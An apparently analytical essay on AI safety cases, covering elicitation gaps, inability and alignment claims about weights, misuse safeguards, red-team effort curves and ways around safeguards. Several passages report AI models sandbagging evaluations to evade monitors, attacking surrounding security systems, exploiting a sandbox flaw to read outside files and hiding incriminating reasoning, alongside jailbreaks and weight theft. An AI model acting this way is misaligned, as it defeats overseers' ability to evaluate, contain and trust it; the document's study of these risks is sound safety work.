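Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full capability in a test through prompting, tools, fine-tuning or more computation. The elicitation gap is the difference between the best result achievable with the permitted additions and the test result. If testers find a better configuration, they know the gap was at least as large as the improvement, but they cannot show that it has closed because they cannot run every configuration.

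An inability argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, but a test gives only a lower limit. The author has to argue how far the upper limit could be above the tested one, and that argument depends on which scaffolds, tools and computing budgets are permitted. A provider that hosts its model can restrict these, but a developer that publishes the weights in practice permits all of them, so claims about the weights in every deployment are especially hard to support.

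Developers can leave a margin for the gap, but a later addition may use it up. In a hypothetical example, a developer decides that its model must not be able to complete more than 50% of a set of hacking tasks. Testers give it a command line and 5 million tokens per task, and it completes 35%. The developer treats the remaining 15 percentage points as its safety margin and releases the model. A year later, an outside company publishes a plugin that lets the model search a database of known software flaws.

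| Configuration, with the same weights throughout (invented numbers) | Tasks completed | Margin left |
|---|---|---|
| Command line, 5 million tokens | 35% | 15 points |
| Command line and plugin, 5 million tokens | 46% | 4 points |
| Command line and plugin, 50 million tokens | 53% | None, 3 points over the limit |

If the best configuration at release would have reached 40%, the gap was 5 points and the margin covered it. The plugin and the larger budget later widened the gap to 18 points. Nobody retrained the model, and the original test was accurate for the configuration tested. The error was to keep treating its result as a limit on the model after the available tools and budget had changed.

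In its study with Irregular, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could take it past a threshold in a risk assessment. AISI did not report this result for a particular model, but the curves measured in the study make it credible.

Davidson and colleagues proposed a safety buffer, in which developers would put protective measures in place at a capability level below the one they consider dangerous. METR has used a comparable margin based on time. When it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated its time-horizon trend aggressively over the following six months before judging the risk low, and said that it could not rule out a break in the trend. It also relied partly on OpenAI's own assertions about elicitation, so outside readers of such an assessment have to trust the developer about the quantity the margin is meant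 to cover.

A buffer can only be as good as the estimate of what people will add later. AISI lists new tools, such as web search, and new third-party agent frameworks among the reasons to retest a model after release. In the invented example, a test on the day the plugin appeared would have shown that most of the margin was gone.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

The elicitation gap may shrink as models improve, because a model that can plan its own work and notice its own mistakes should gain little from a scaffold that forces it to do so. Developers could then worry about the gap less. Some evidence suggests the gap is shrinking. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares the strongest model in a minimal agent with the strongest model in the best externally built scaffold. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of software engineering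 tasks, the difference was greatest in late 2024, when scaffolding raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but it has since narrowed. AISI does not know whether this is because scaffolds matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold builders have not yet caught up with the latest models.

METR's comparison of scaffolds is stronger evidence. METR tests models in its own simple scaffolds, although companies have put much work into coding products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. To compare the two approaches, it measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, and of GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose and rate each action. When METR resampled the data many times, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

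METR cautions that it tested only two models, that its adaptation of the products was rough in places, and that a version of GPT-5 made for Codex might have done better. It also notes that the products are designed for a person to check in from time to time, and that GPT-5 often ended a run by offering more help even though there was no user. Still, if elaborate scaffolding greatly improved these models' performance, some of that improvement should have appeared in the results.

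Training may partly explain why the gap has narrowed. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues counted a request to think step by step as an addition to the model, with a gain of more than 9 on many benchmarks. Newer reasoning models think step by step without being asked, because developers have trained that capability into their weights, so a scaffold that prompts them to do it is redundant.

Other additions still matter. Every configuration in METR's comparison had tools and a budget of millions of tokens, so METR was comparing one well-equipped agent with another. Astra, a much newer model, lost more than a third of its score when the harness did not preserve its hidden reasoning. AISI found that newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. It estimated that the most capable models were improving about 60% faster on the hacking tasks at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If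 evaluators keep the budget fixed at 2.5 million, they will underestimate each new generation of models by more than the last.

Starace preregistered and tested the prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. On the harder tasks, the most capable of the three Anthropic models gained the most from the structured scaffolds once faulty runs were excluded, while GPT-5.5's performance changed little. Sensitivity to the scaffold seemed to depend more on the model's family than on its capability. Land expects the advantage of systems like his over their best single model to narrow as models improve, and reports that new releases had already begun to narrow it. That could hold for elaborate ways of combining answers but not for memory or computing budget, so a developer that measured a small gap on its last model would have to measure it again on the next.

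## Claims about the weights that are meant to hold in every deployment

A safety claim about a model's weights would let one argument cover everything anyone builds on them, but such a claim is demanding. Let *w* be a set of weights and *C* a class of configurations, each with its own scaffold, tools, prompts, computing budget and use. The claim is that *R*(*w*, *c*) ≤ *L* for every configuration *c* in *C*, where *R* is the risk of a named harm and *L* is the highest acceptable risk. The claim is false if even one configuration in *C* has a risk above *L*.

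One bad answer does not necessarily refute the claim, because *L* may allow rare failures. A counterexample has to be a setup that fails more often than *L* allows. An author who learns of one can exclude it from the class, but if the weights are public, excluding it does not change the risk.

### The strongest-configuration premise

Testers can try only a few configurations, and even a random sample can miss dangerous ones. If they draw 300 configurations at random and none fails, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the class would fail (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the model has a million deployments, up to 10,000 of them could still be dangerous, and someone who wants to cause harm will look for those.

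Authors therefore usually need the further premise that the tested configuration is at least as strong as any that users will build while the claim is valid. If that configuration stays below the limit and no other in the class is stronger, the whole class passes. The argument depends mostly on this premise, because it lets one good test replace millions.

A claim about the weights that is meant to hold in every deployment is easiest to defend when testers have advantages that users lack, such as a version of the model without refusal training, a larger token budget, or specialists who build tools for the task. A provider that hosts the model can preserve those advantages by limiting tokens and refusing to let customers fine-tune. The claim is also easier to defend if it is valid for only a few months, and if scores barely change when testers vary the scaffold and budget. AISI measured steep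 gains on hacking tasks, which suggests that scores often change much more than that. Testers also have to find the strongest configuration for each harm separately, because a scaffold with an excellent debugger may help a lot with hacking but not with biology.

Buhl and colleagues include future improvements in their sketch as an explicit assumption. They leave a margin for a year of expected progress in scaffolding and prompting, and for further training that uses over 10% of the computation spent on pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer must prepare a new safety case. This rule is workable for a hosted model because the developer can restrict access in the meantime, but if the weights are public, people will keep their copies after the safety case has expired.

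The premise also assumes that the model performed as well as it could in the test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, when testers pushed the model to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. A low score is weaker evidence of inability if the model could have faked it. The finding doesn't show that Astra hid anything in its ordinary tests, where OpenAI found it less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break safety restrictions.

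### Inability, and why it covers less each year

Inability arguments work well for claims about the weights, because if no configuration gives the model a capability, it doesn't matter what anyone prompts or intends. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability, but they also expected developers to need other arguments eventually, because models improve while the limits they must stay under don't change. Developers already need other arguments for some claims.

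In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Critical level for hacking ability is above the High level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached it. OpenAI lost the inability claim on 7 August, because that claim requires the developer to rule out the capability.

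Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known flaws. A perfect score doesn't show the upper limit of the model's ability, and Astra might have seen some of the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, during which Astra also found and used two unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

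OpenAI describes Astra as Critical "with the right tools and access". Even with that qualification, a claim that the model is safe in every configuration fails, because one dangerous configuration refutes it. The qualification does matter for other claims, such as those about what an ordinary customer could get from the model. The published benchmark results do not show this, because they came from an access tier meant for defensive security work. OpenAI now bases its argument for release on safeguards, alignment and monitoring.

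For two recent models, Anthropic has narrowed its claim of inability from known chemical and biological weapons to new ones. A model reaches the company's CB-1 threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons of these kinds. CB-2 concerns new weapons, which take rare expertise to develop. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) reports that the company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having CB-1 capabilities and found that it does not reach CB-2. In October, Anthropic made the same two judgements about Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, so it no longer claims inability to help with known weapons even for a model well behind its best.

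The remaining claim has also become less certain. In June 2026, Anthropic said its judgement that Claude Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 was much less clear than its judgements about earlier models. Its safeguards for Opus 5.5 are broader than those for Opus 5 and restrict some biology research as well as requests for weapons, so Anthropic is not relying on the CB-2 finding alone.

Testing for CB-2 is also laborious. In an independent review of the public evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR noted that Anthropic depends on human-intensive evaluations. Testers can rerun an automated test whenever a new scaffold comes out, but they cannot easily reassemble a group of specialists each time. The more a finding depends on trials with specialists, the harder it is to keep the strongest-configuration premise up to date.

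Anthropic concluded that Haiku 5.5 does not reach CB-2, based on automated tests and the fact that more capable Claude models do not reach it. The comparison with other models saves a lot of work and its conclusion is probably right, but it assumes that those models are better at every relevant skill. In one part of one test, Haiku was better than Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. However, it struggled to use its predictions to design new sequences, which supports Anthropic's conclusion.

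### Missing knowledge

A model that is very capable in other ways may still fail at a dangerous task because it never learned the relevant facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) investigated whether developers can create such ignorance by removing text from the training data before training. They wanted a safeguard that would survive in published weights, which anyone can train further. Developers had added earlier safeguards after pre-training, and attackers had consistently undone them within several hundred steps of further training.

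O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed about 8% of the pre-training documents, those containing at least two terms from a list drawn from biology papers. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored those it classified as harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the options alone. In another version, the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

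They then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, using 305 million tokens of biology text over 10,000 training steps, which took about 17 hours on two processors. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not improve the filtered models' knowledge of the dangerous material.

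This is good evidence that ignorance can last, but only against an attacker with a limited budget. The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training. The margin in Buhl and colleagues' sketch allows for over 10% of the pre-training computation, more than 150 times as much. The experiment also tested factual knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. A leading model, which is far larger, might infer some of the missing facts from the biology that remained.

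Supplying the information at run time is much easier than retraining. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 further questions, each with a summary of a biology paper that contained the answer. The filtered models performed well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using the summaries, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

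An agent with web search is therefore a counterexample to the claim that no deployment of the model will use this knowledge, even if the weights do not contain it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could find the text without the model, so the model may add little. That is reassuring if the text is easy to follow, but less so if the person needs help understanding it or adapting it to their equipment.

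Developers can also withhold training in a skill. *Claude Opus 5*, Zvi's commentary on that model's system card, suggests that the model is weaker at hacking and biological threats partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. Selective training may have slowed the growth of those skills, but Anthropic still treated Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the inability claim for known weapons no longer held.

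### Alignment in any setting

An alignment claim at this level is that the model would not cause the harm in any setting, even if it were able to. Such a claim would be very valuable because it could remain true as capabilities grow. No published safety case appears to have been accepted on the basis of such a claim alone.

One obstacle is that testers have no clear way to identify the configuration in which a model will behave worst. They know where to look for the upper limit of its capability, because better tools and more computation usually increase capability. But a model might resist heavy pressure from an attacker and then misbehave in a dull office task because of an oddly worded instruction.

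Even a short standing instruction can change how a model behaves. Anthropic tested how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledged other viewpoints when discussing politics. It did so 41.4% of the time through the developer API with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes an instruction to be even-handed. This difference would cause little harm, but an author who claims that a tendency holds in every setting has to explain why that tendency will not shift in the same way.

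Good test results also tend to show that bad behaviour has become rarer, not that it is impossible. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI used the hardest tasks from that evaluation to test whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its work. Sol tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but in a setting that OpenAI had reason to examine closely. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra was still flagged for serious misaligned behaviour, with about half as many flags as Sol. Some may have been false alarms, but an author who claims good behaviour in every setting would have to account for every flag.

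Anthropic's own assessments are cautious in the same way. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) includes the heading "No dangerous coherent misaligned goals, limited context-dependent misalignment", which allows for a model that has no harmful plan but still behaves badly in some contexts. In July, Anthropic assessed the overall alignment risk of Opus 5 as very low. In August, it raised its estimate of this kind of risk to low because newly disclosed incidents in cybersecurity testing had made it less certain.

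A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Buhl and colleagues therefore expect safety cases to increasingly need evidence from a model's internal workings or its training. In 2024 they said that even developers did not understand these well enough. The reasoning that models write before they act offers a partial view of their internal workings, but it may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and wants ways to audit alignment that go beyond reading that reasoning. If the weights are public, users can also train good behaviour away.

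### Harm that depends on what the model cannot see

Even a perfectly well-behaved model could help an attacker if the request doesn't reveal its malicious purpose. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a phishing email that tells the recipient about an urgent deadline and asks them to open a link. The text of the email is ordinary. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. A model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid ever writing a phishing email.

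Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about biological weapons. The hard steps include obtaining materials and keeping cells alive in a laboratory, and most questions about these steps would be general biology questions. Someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context later. In each case, the attacker decides how much the model sees. A more intelligent or better-intentioned model would still lack the missing facts, as would a conscientious copywriter given the same request. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, as email scanners and lists of blocked sites do for phishing.

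Narayanan and Kapoor limit the argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allow exceptions for output that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it when a reader pointed out that the model has no way to determine whether the subject consented. Many developers have their models refuse to produce any nudes, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider worthwhile. A developer can therefore do without the missing context if it is willing to refuse a whole category of requests, including harmless ones. This is acceptable for nude images, but refusing to write any emails would block far too many harmless requests.

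This argument does not apply to inability claims, because a model that cannot find unknown flaws in a hardened browser cannot find them for an attacker who conceals their purpose either. Every product built on the weights inherits this limit, so whoever makes the claim does not need to know what the products are. Filtering the training data has the same advantage, because a model that lacks dangerous knowledge doesn't have to recognise a harmful request. In both cases, the limit no longer holds if a product supplies what the weights lack through a search tool, a second model or further training.

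Narayanan and Kapoor are right about phishing, and the reply is right about unusual capabilities. Writing a persuasive phishing email takes skills that many harmless tasks also need. Designing a new pathogen may require an ability that few harmless tasks need, which is why Anthropic can still try to defend a CB-2 claim. But this difference shrinks as models improve at research in general, because work on an unfamiliar pathogen requires many of the same skills as work on a new vaccine.

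### What a weights-level claim can still do

A claim that covers one harm, a stated class of configurations and a limited period can save many other people work. A hospital that uses a model to summarise patient records cannot test whether the model could help design a weapon. If the developer has good evidence that it could not, the hospital can concentrate on errors in the summaries and on who can read them. Barrett and colleagues found that customers would benefit from a component case, a safety case for the model that they could use in their own argument, but that developers of frontier models do not currently provide one.

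Developers can also use the findings to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 with the chemical and biological protections it had used for Opus 5, and reserved the broader protections for Opus 5.5. A failed inability claim can also inform this decision. Once OpenAI could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, it knew it would need other measures to prevent harm that it had expected the model to be unable to cause.

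Once weights are published, the developer cannot make anyone keep the safeguards around them, so only claims about the weights themselves still hold. A defensible claim might be that training the model on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text does not restore a specified body of knowledge. The claim would have to exclude text supplied at run time, and it would not establish that the model is safe. But an outside tester could check it in less than a day on two processors, and a customer would know how much retraining the evidence covers.

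## Claims about the served model with its safeguards

If a developer can no longer claim that its model is unable to help with an attack, it may still be able to claim that attackers cannot get that help from its service. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) contrasts inability arguments with safety cases based on mitigations, in which the developer argues that explicit measures stop people from misusing a capability the model has. The system being assured in such a case is the served model.

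### The parts, and who can change them

| Part | What it contributes to the argument | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how much harm the other parts have to prevent | The developer, or anyone who obtains a copy |
| Refusal training | Makes the model itself decline harmful requests | The developer, and any customer allowed to fine-tune |
| System prompt | Adds standing instructions for a particular product | The provider in its own apps, the customer elsewhere |
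| Input and output classifiers | Block requests and answers, and log the incident | The provider, often within a day |
| Identity checks and access tiers | Determine who gets which safeguards, and make new accounts harder to open | The provider, and the customer's administrators |
| Monitoring | Finds patterns that no single message reveals | The provider, if it can see the traffic |
| Account removal | Costs an attacker time | The provider |
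| Routing and fallback | Passes a flagged request to a weaker model | The provider |

A safeguard supports claims only about the users it reaches. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Companies that build on the model through the developer API write their own system prompts, so a safety case that covers API use cannot rely on those instructions. The same weights can also refuse more requests from some accounts than from others. OpenAI trained Astra with a stricter refusal boundary and applies it to accounts it assesses as higher risk. A claim about Astra's refusals therefore depends partly on how well OpenAI identifies those accounts.

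If a service passes some requests to a fallback model, that model is also inside the system boundary. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on deeplearning.ai, explains that classifiers in Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, flag requests about subjects such as hacking and biology. The service then refuses the request or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. A safety case for Fable 5 with this fallback also has to show that Opus 4.8's answers to the flagged requests are safe.

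Anthropic had planned to weaken the model's answers to a few requests about building frontier models without telling the user. According to Zvi's commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it dropped the plan within 48 hours after a very negative reaction. Such a hidden safeguard would have made outside testing harder, because a tester who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model was incapable or the provider had weakened the answer.

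### Measuring the effort of getting past safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case for a hypothetical AI assistant. The assistant's developer has found that, without safeguards, the model would meaningfully help people cause some large-scale harm. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the expected harm stays below a limit. The argument covers novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and it counts an attempt only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks.

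Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. A red team, a group of people paid to get past the safeguards, then tries to obtain answers. The developer records how long each person spent and grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red teamer that relates time spent on evasion to the number of requests fulfilled.

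In a safety case, the effort needed to bypass the safeguards is more informative than the refusal rate. A service might block 99% of harmful requests and still be weak if an attacker can find a reliable bypass in one afternoon.

Constant bans would waste the red team's time, so Clymer and colleagues test bans separately. In the main test, red teamers keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A second red team tries to get past the identity checks, which helps the developer estimate how much time to add. Experts then adjust the estimate for methods that would be illegal to test.

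During the test, the developer repairs weaknesses in the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, but in service it does so only every 24 hours. Clymer and colleagues call this difference conservative because, in their example, experts judge that a novice gains nothing from more than three answers a day. If that judgement is wrong, the red team faces stronger safeguards than real attackers do.

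### From effort to risk

The developer then estimates uplift, the extra expected harm that the assistant causes. The yearly risk in any situation is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance that a novice who spends time *t* succeeds, and *f*(*t*) describes how much time novices are willing to spend. Uplift is *R* with the safeguarded assistant minus *R* with no assistant.

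Safeguards reduce *R* by causing delay. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day and spends *E*(*r*) days evading safeguards over *r* requests. If *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after *t* days without safeguards and *p′*(*t*) is the chance with them, then *p′*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*(*r*/*Q*). The novice reaches the same chance of success *E*(*r*) days later, and many novices will have given up by then.

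Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year, and that a novice makes three requests a day and has no chance of success before receiving 90 answers and a 10% chance after. Without safeguards, getting 90 answers takes 30 days. If half of all novices persist that long, the expected number of successes is one a year (20 × 0.5 × 0.1). Judging by the red team's curves, evading the safeguards would add 60 days. Only 5% of novices persist for the full 90 days, so expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. With no assistant at all, reaching the same 10% chance takes 180 days and only 1% persist, which gives 0.02 successes a year. The uplift from the model with its safeguards is therefore 0.08 successes a year (0.1 − 0.02).

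If the limit is 0.1, the assistant passes. But if 10% of novices would persist for 90 days, the uplift is 0.18 and the assistant fails, even though the red team's results are the same. The argument depends as much on an expert's guess about how long criminals would persist as on the test of the safeguards, and no red team can check that guess. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but argue that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

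### Keeping below the limit after release

Clymer and colleagues want the red team to keep working after release, because many more people can then look for weaknesses in the safeguards. The team searches the internet for new ways around them and can buy methods on black markets. The developer feeds the results into the uplift model. If risk is forecast to exceed the limit, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

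To find out whether a month would be enough, they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that gets any request answered as if there were no safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because novices still needed time to use the answers. A developer would have to repeat the simulation for its own model and the harm it is concerned about. One month is only a placeholder, and it would be too long if a universal jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days.

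The restriction to novices also matters because the argument rests partly on a separate claim, based on expert assessment, that the assistant adds no risk above the limit in any other way. That claim would be hard to support for a model as good at hacking as Astra. The threat model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers well-resourced attackers, smaller operations, and harmful actions the model takes without a malicious user.

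### Two products from the same weights

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with safeguards that block certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and other high-risk fields. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and direct access is limited to vetted people and organisations.

Anthropic bases its findings about chemical and biological weapons on tests of Mythos. It treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities (for known weapons) and finds, with some uncertainty, that the model falls short of CB-2 (for new ones). Both findings also apply to Fable's weights, which are the same as Mythos's. Anthropic judges the catastrophic risk from known weapons to be low but not negligible. That judgement also depends on classifiers, control over who gets exemptions from them, rewards for reporting weaknesses, rapid response to jailbreaks, and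 security against theft.

Anthropic also says it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable. This finding is about Fable's safeguards, so it doesn't apply to a Mythos customer who is exempt from some of them.

The names do not fully identify the configuration Anthropic tested. Its system card describes Mythos in one place as having "more permissive safeguards" and in another as having "no safeguards". In the expert trials on weapons, testers generally used an earlier version trained only to be helpful, because refusals could have lowered the scores. A safety case for the configuration that vetted customers receive would have to list the safeguards that remain for each group of customers.

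Refusals can change which side of a threshold a result falls on. OpenAI gave Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, with an expert baseline of 80% as the indicative threshold. Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% when OpenAI counted every refusal as correct to get an upper bound. An author making a claim about the weights has to use the 90% figure, because removing the refusals might reveal the knowledge. The 63.3% figure describes what the testers got from the version of the model they tested.

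OpenAI makes one finding about the Astra model, that it has reached the Critical level for hacking, and another about its safeguards, that they are sufficient for the public launch. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the public version is limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocks the creation of exploits, which are working attacks on software flaws. Users approved through OpenAI's Daybreak programme were to get more access later. Their version has weaker refusals, so the finding about the public launch does not cover it without further argument.

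The name of an access tier doesn't identify a configuration. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes the Daybreak Blue tier as having "safeguards tailored to authorized defensive security work". Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes the same tier as giving access to GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. A safety case based on the first description could make quite different claims from one based on the second.

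OpenAI's help page for Daybreak describes the arrangement more precisely. With Blue, Sol refuses less than usual, but Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user belongs to an organisation approved for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. Approval takes effect only once the organisation's administrator has enabled access and the setting is on for the request. The same model's safeguards can therefore differ between employees of the same company, and between requests from the same employee.

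### Routes around the safeguards

All this applies to people who use the service as the provider intends. People can also access the same weights in other ways, with some of the safeguards changed or missing, and a safety case has to cover each of these or explicitly exclude it.

Trusted users are the most obvious route. OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* reports thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations. Someone in a group that large may lose a password or use the access for unapproved work, and OpenAI's threat model includes both possibilities. A safety case that covers trusted users needs evidence about stolen accounts as well as the initial vetting.

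Vetting may also apply only to direct access. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review, runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to every Claude Enterprise customer. The access programme for Mythos does not screen these customers, so the argument that the product is safe has to rest on the product's limits. Those limits may be enough, since the product does one job and customers cannot ask it for anything else as freely as they could ask a chatbot.

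Resale weakens identity checks and account removal. OpenAI forbids Daybreak customers to resell their access, pass it on to outside users or build it into products for others. If a reseller breaks these rules and puts hundreds of users behind one login, the provider may see only one customer with unusual activity. OpenAI also offers some Daybreak models through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. An author who includes cloud access in the safety case has to say who checks identities there, who runs the classifiers and who can close an account.

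Fine-tuning changes the weights that the red team tested. Further training can quickly weaken a model's refusals, as O'Brien and colleagues described for models with published weights. A hosted service would still have its classifiers, but the safety case author could no longer rely on the model's own refusals. The author can repeat the red-team test on fine-tuned versions, or exclude fine-tuning from the safety case if the provider actually disallows it.

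A developer's staff may use a model before most of its public safeguards exist. The attack on Hugging Face came from this kind of internal use. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards it used for its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. If that is right, a safety case for the public service could have been sound without covering the incident. OpenAI now requires safeguards for internal use of Astra too, including isolation, encrypted copies of the weights, and monitors that alert people who can stop the work.

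Outside evaluators may need the same kind of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested Astra with the production classifiers off because they would have hidden some of the model's capabilities. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, an evaluator saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity. Such tests give good evidence about capability, but they also involve using the model with fewer safeguards, so someone has to argue that each test itself is safe.

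Someone who steals the weights gets the refusal training but none of the other safeguards. Clymer and colleagues address the removal of safeguards in a single line, stating that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That might be reasonable for an assistant with modest capabilities. But a government would have a strong reason to steal a model that can find unknown flaws in hardened software, so the developer of such a model needs a proper security argument instead.

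Excluding a route from the case does not remove its risk. In the invented example, the public service used 0.08 of a limit of 0.1. If the limit applies to the model as a whole, trusted users, staff, evaluators and thieves may add only 0.02 in total. An author can leave theft to a separate security case, but the limit then has to be divided between the two cases.

### Failing together, and repair

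Even on the public route, an attacker who gets past one safeguard may get past the next in the same way. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, so 8.5% got past its refusal training. If a classifier missed 5% of harmful answers and the two safeguards failed independently, about 0.4% of the requests would get past both. If they tended to fail on the same requests, the figure could be as high as 5%, about twelve times as much.

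The two safeguards probably share some failures, because they read much of the same text. OpenAI's threat model includes users who combine permissible steps across sessions and accounts into a harmful whole, and any single step contains little that either safeguard could flag. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from its classifiers to reduce shared failures. This should help with unusual wording, but it cannot supply context that both safeguards lack.

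Clymer and colleagues answer part of this objection well. Their red team attacks the refusals and classifiers together, so the curves reflect any method it finds that defeats both, and nobody has to multiply failure rates. OpenAI's published jailbreak tests of Astra leave out the classifiers, so they cannot measure how often the same method defeats both.

A provider can also repair its service after release, which it can't do with published weights. In the hypothetical case, the developer retrains the model and classifiers every day on newly discovered jailbreaks. However, the output classifier detects some of those jailbreaks and some of the incidents that lead to bans, so an attacker who evades it may also delay the repair and keep their account. Rewarding people who report jailbreaks and buying jailbreaks on black markets help because they don't depend on the classifier, but they will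 miss a method that its inventor keeps secret.

Repairing gaps in the safeguards works best against slow harms. A novice who needs weeks of answers to make a weapon can still fail if the developer closes the gap in the second week. Hacking can be much faster. In a laboratory test with up to 64 subagents, Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a hardened browser and another 12 to adapt it to the official release. An attacker who got the same work out of the public service could finish in under two days. Clymer and colleagues leave open the question of harms this fast. Until someone answers it, a safety case about hacking needs evidence that the safeguards can stop an attack while it is under way.

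## Where published safety case sketches draw the line

Researchers have been publishing safety cases, or parts of them, for frontier models since 2024. Feakins and colleagues list 13 such papers and company policies and note that none had gone through formal peer review. The writer of a safety case has to decide what the argument is about, which scaffold and safeguards to include, what surroundings to assume, and how long the conclusion should hold. The table compares three safety cases with an example that Feakins and colleagues wrote to show how they think developers should write one.

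| Safety case | Object | Scaffold and safeguards | Environment | How long it holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues' sketch | An imaginary model, as served | Harmlessness training and an AI monitor that alerts staff; a margin for better scaffolds | Open-ended use by anyone with a free account | Until improvements exceed the margin |
| Clymer and colleagues' misuse case | An imaginary assistant, as served | Refusals, classifiers, identity checks and bans | Novices with less than $30,000 to spend | While forecast risk stays below the limit |
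| Google DeepMind's scheming case | "AI model X" | Not stated, though the argument relies on human oversight | "Deployment Y", inside the company | For immediate successors, within four months |
| Feakins and colleagues' example | A "Frontier AI System" | Controls from development until after release | The top goal names none | The system's whole life |

### A specification and a margin

Buhl and colleagues give the clearest account of the boundary. Their top claim is that "The AI system does not pose unacceptable risk in the deployment context", and they define both the system and the context. Besides the system specification described earlier, they list the assumptions under which the case holds, which can include how people will use the system, how long the case should last, and how well the safeguards work.

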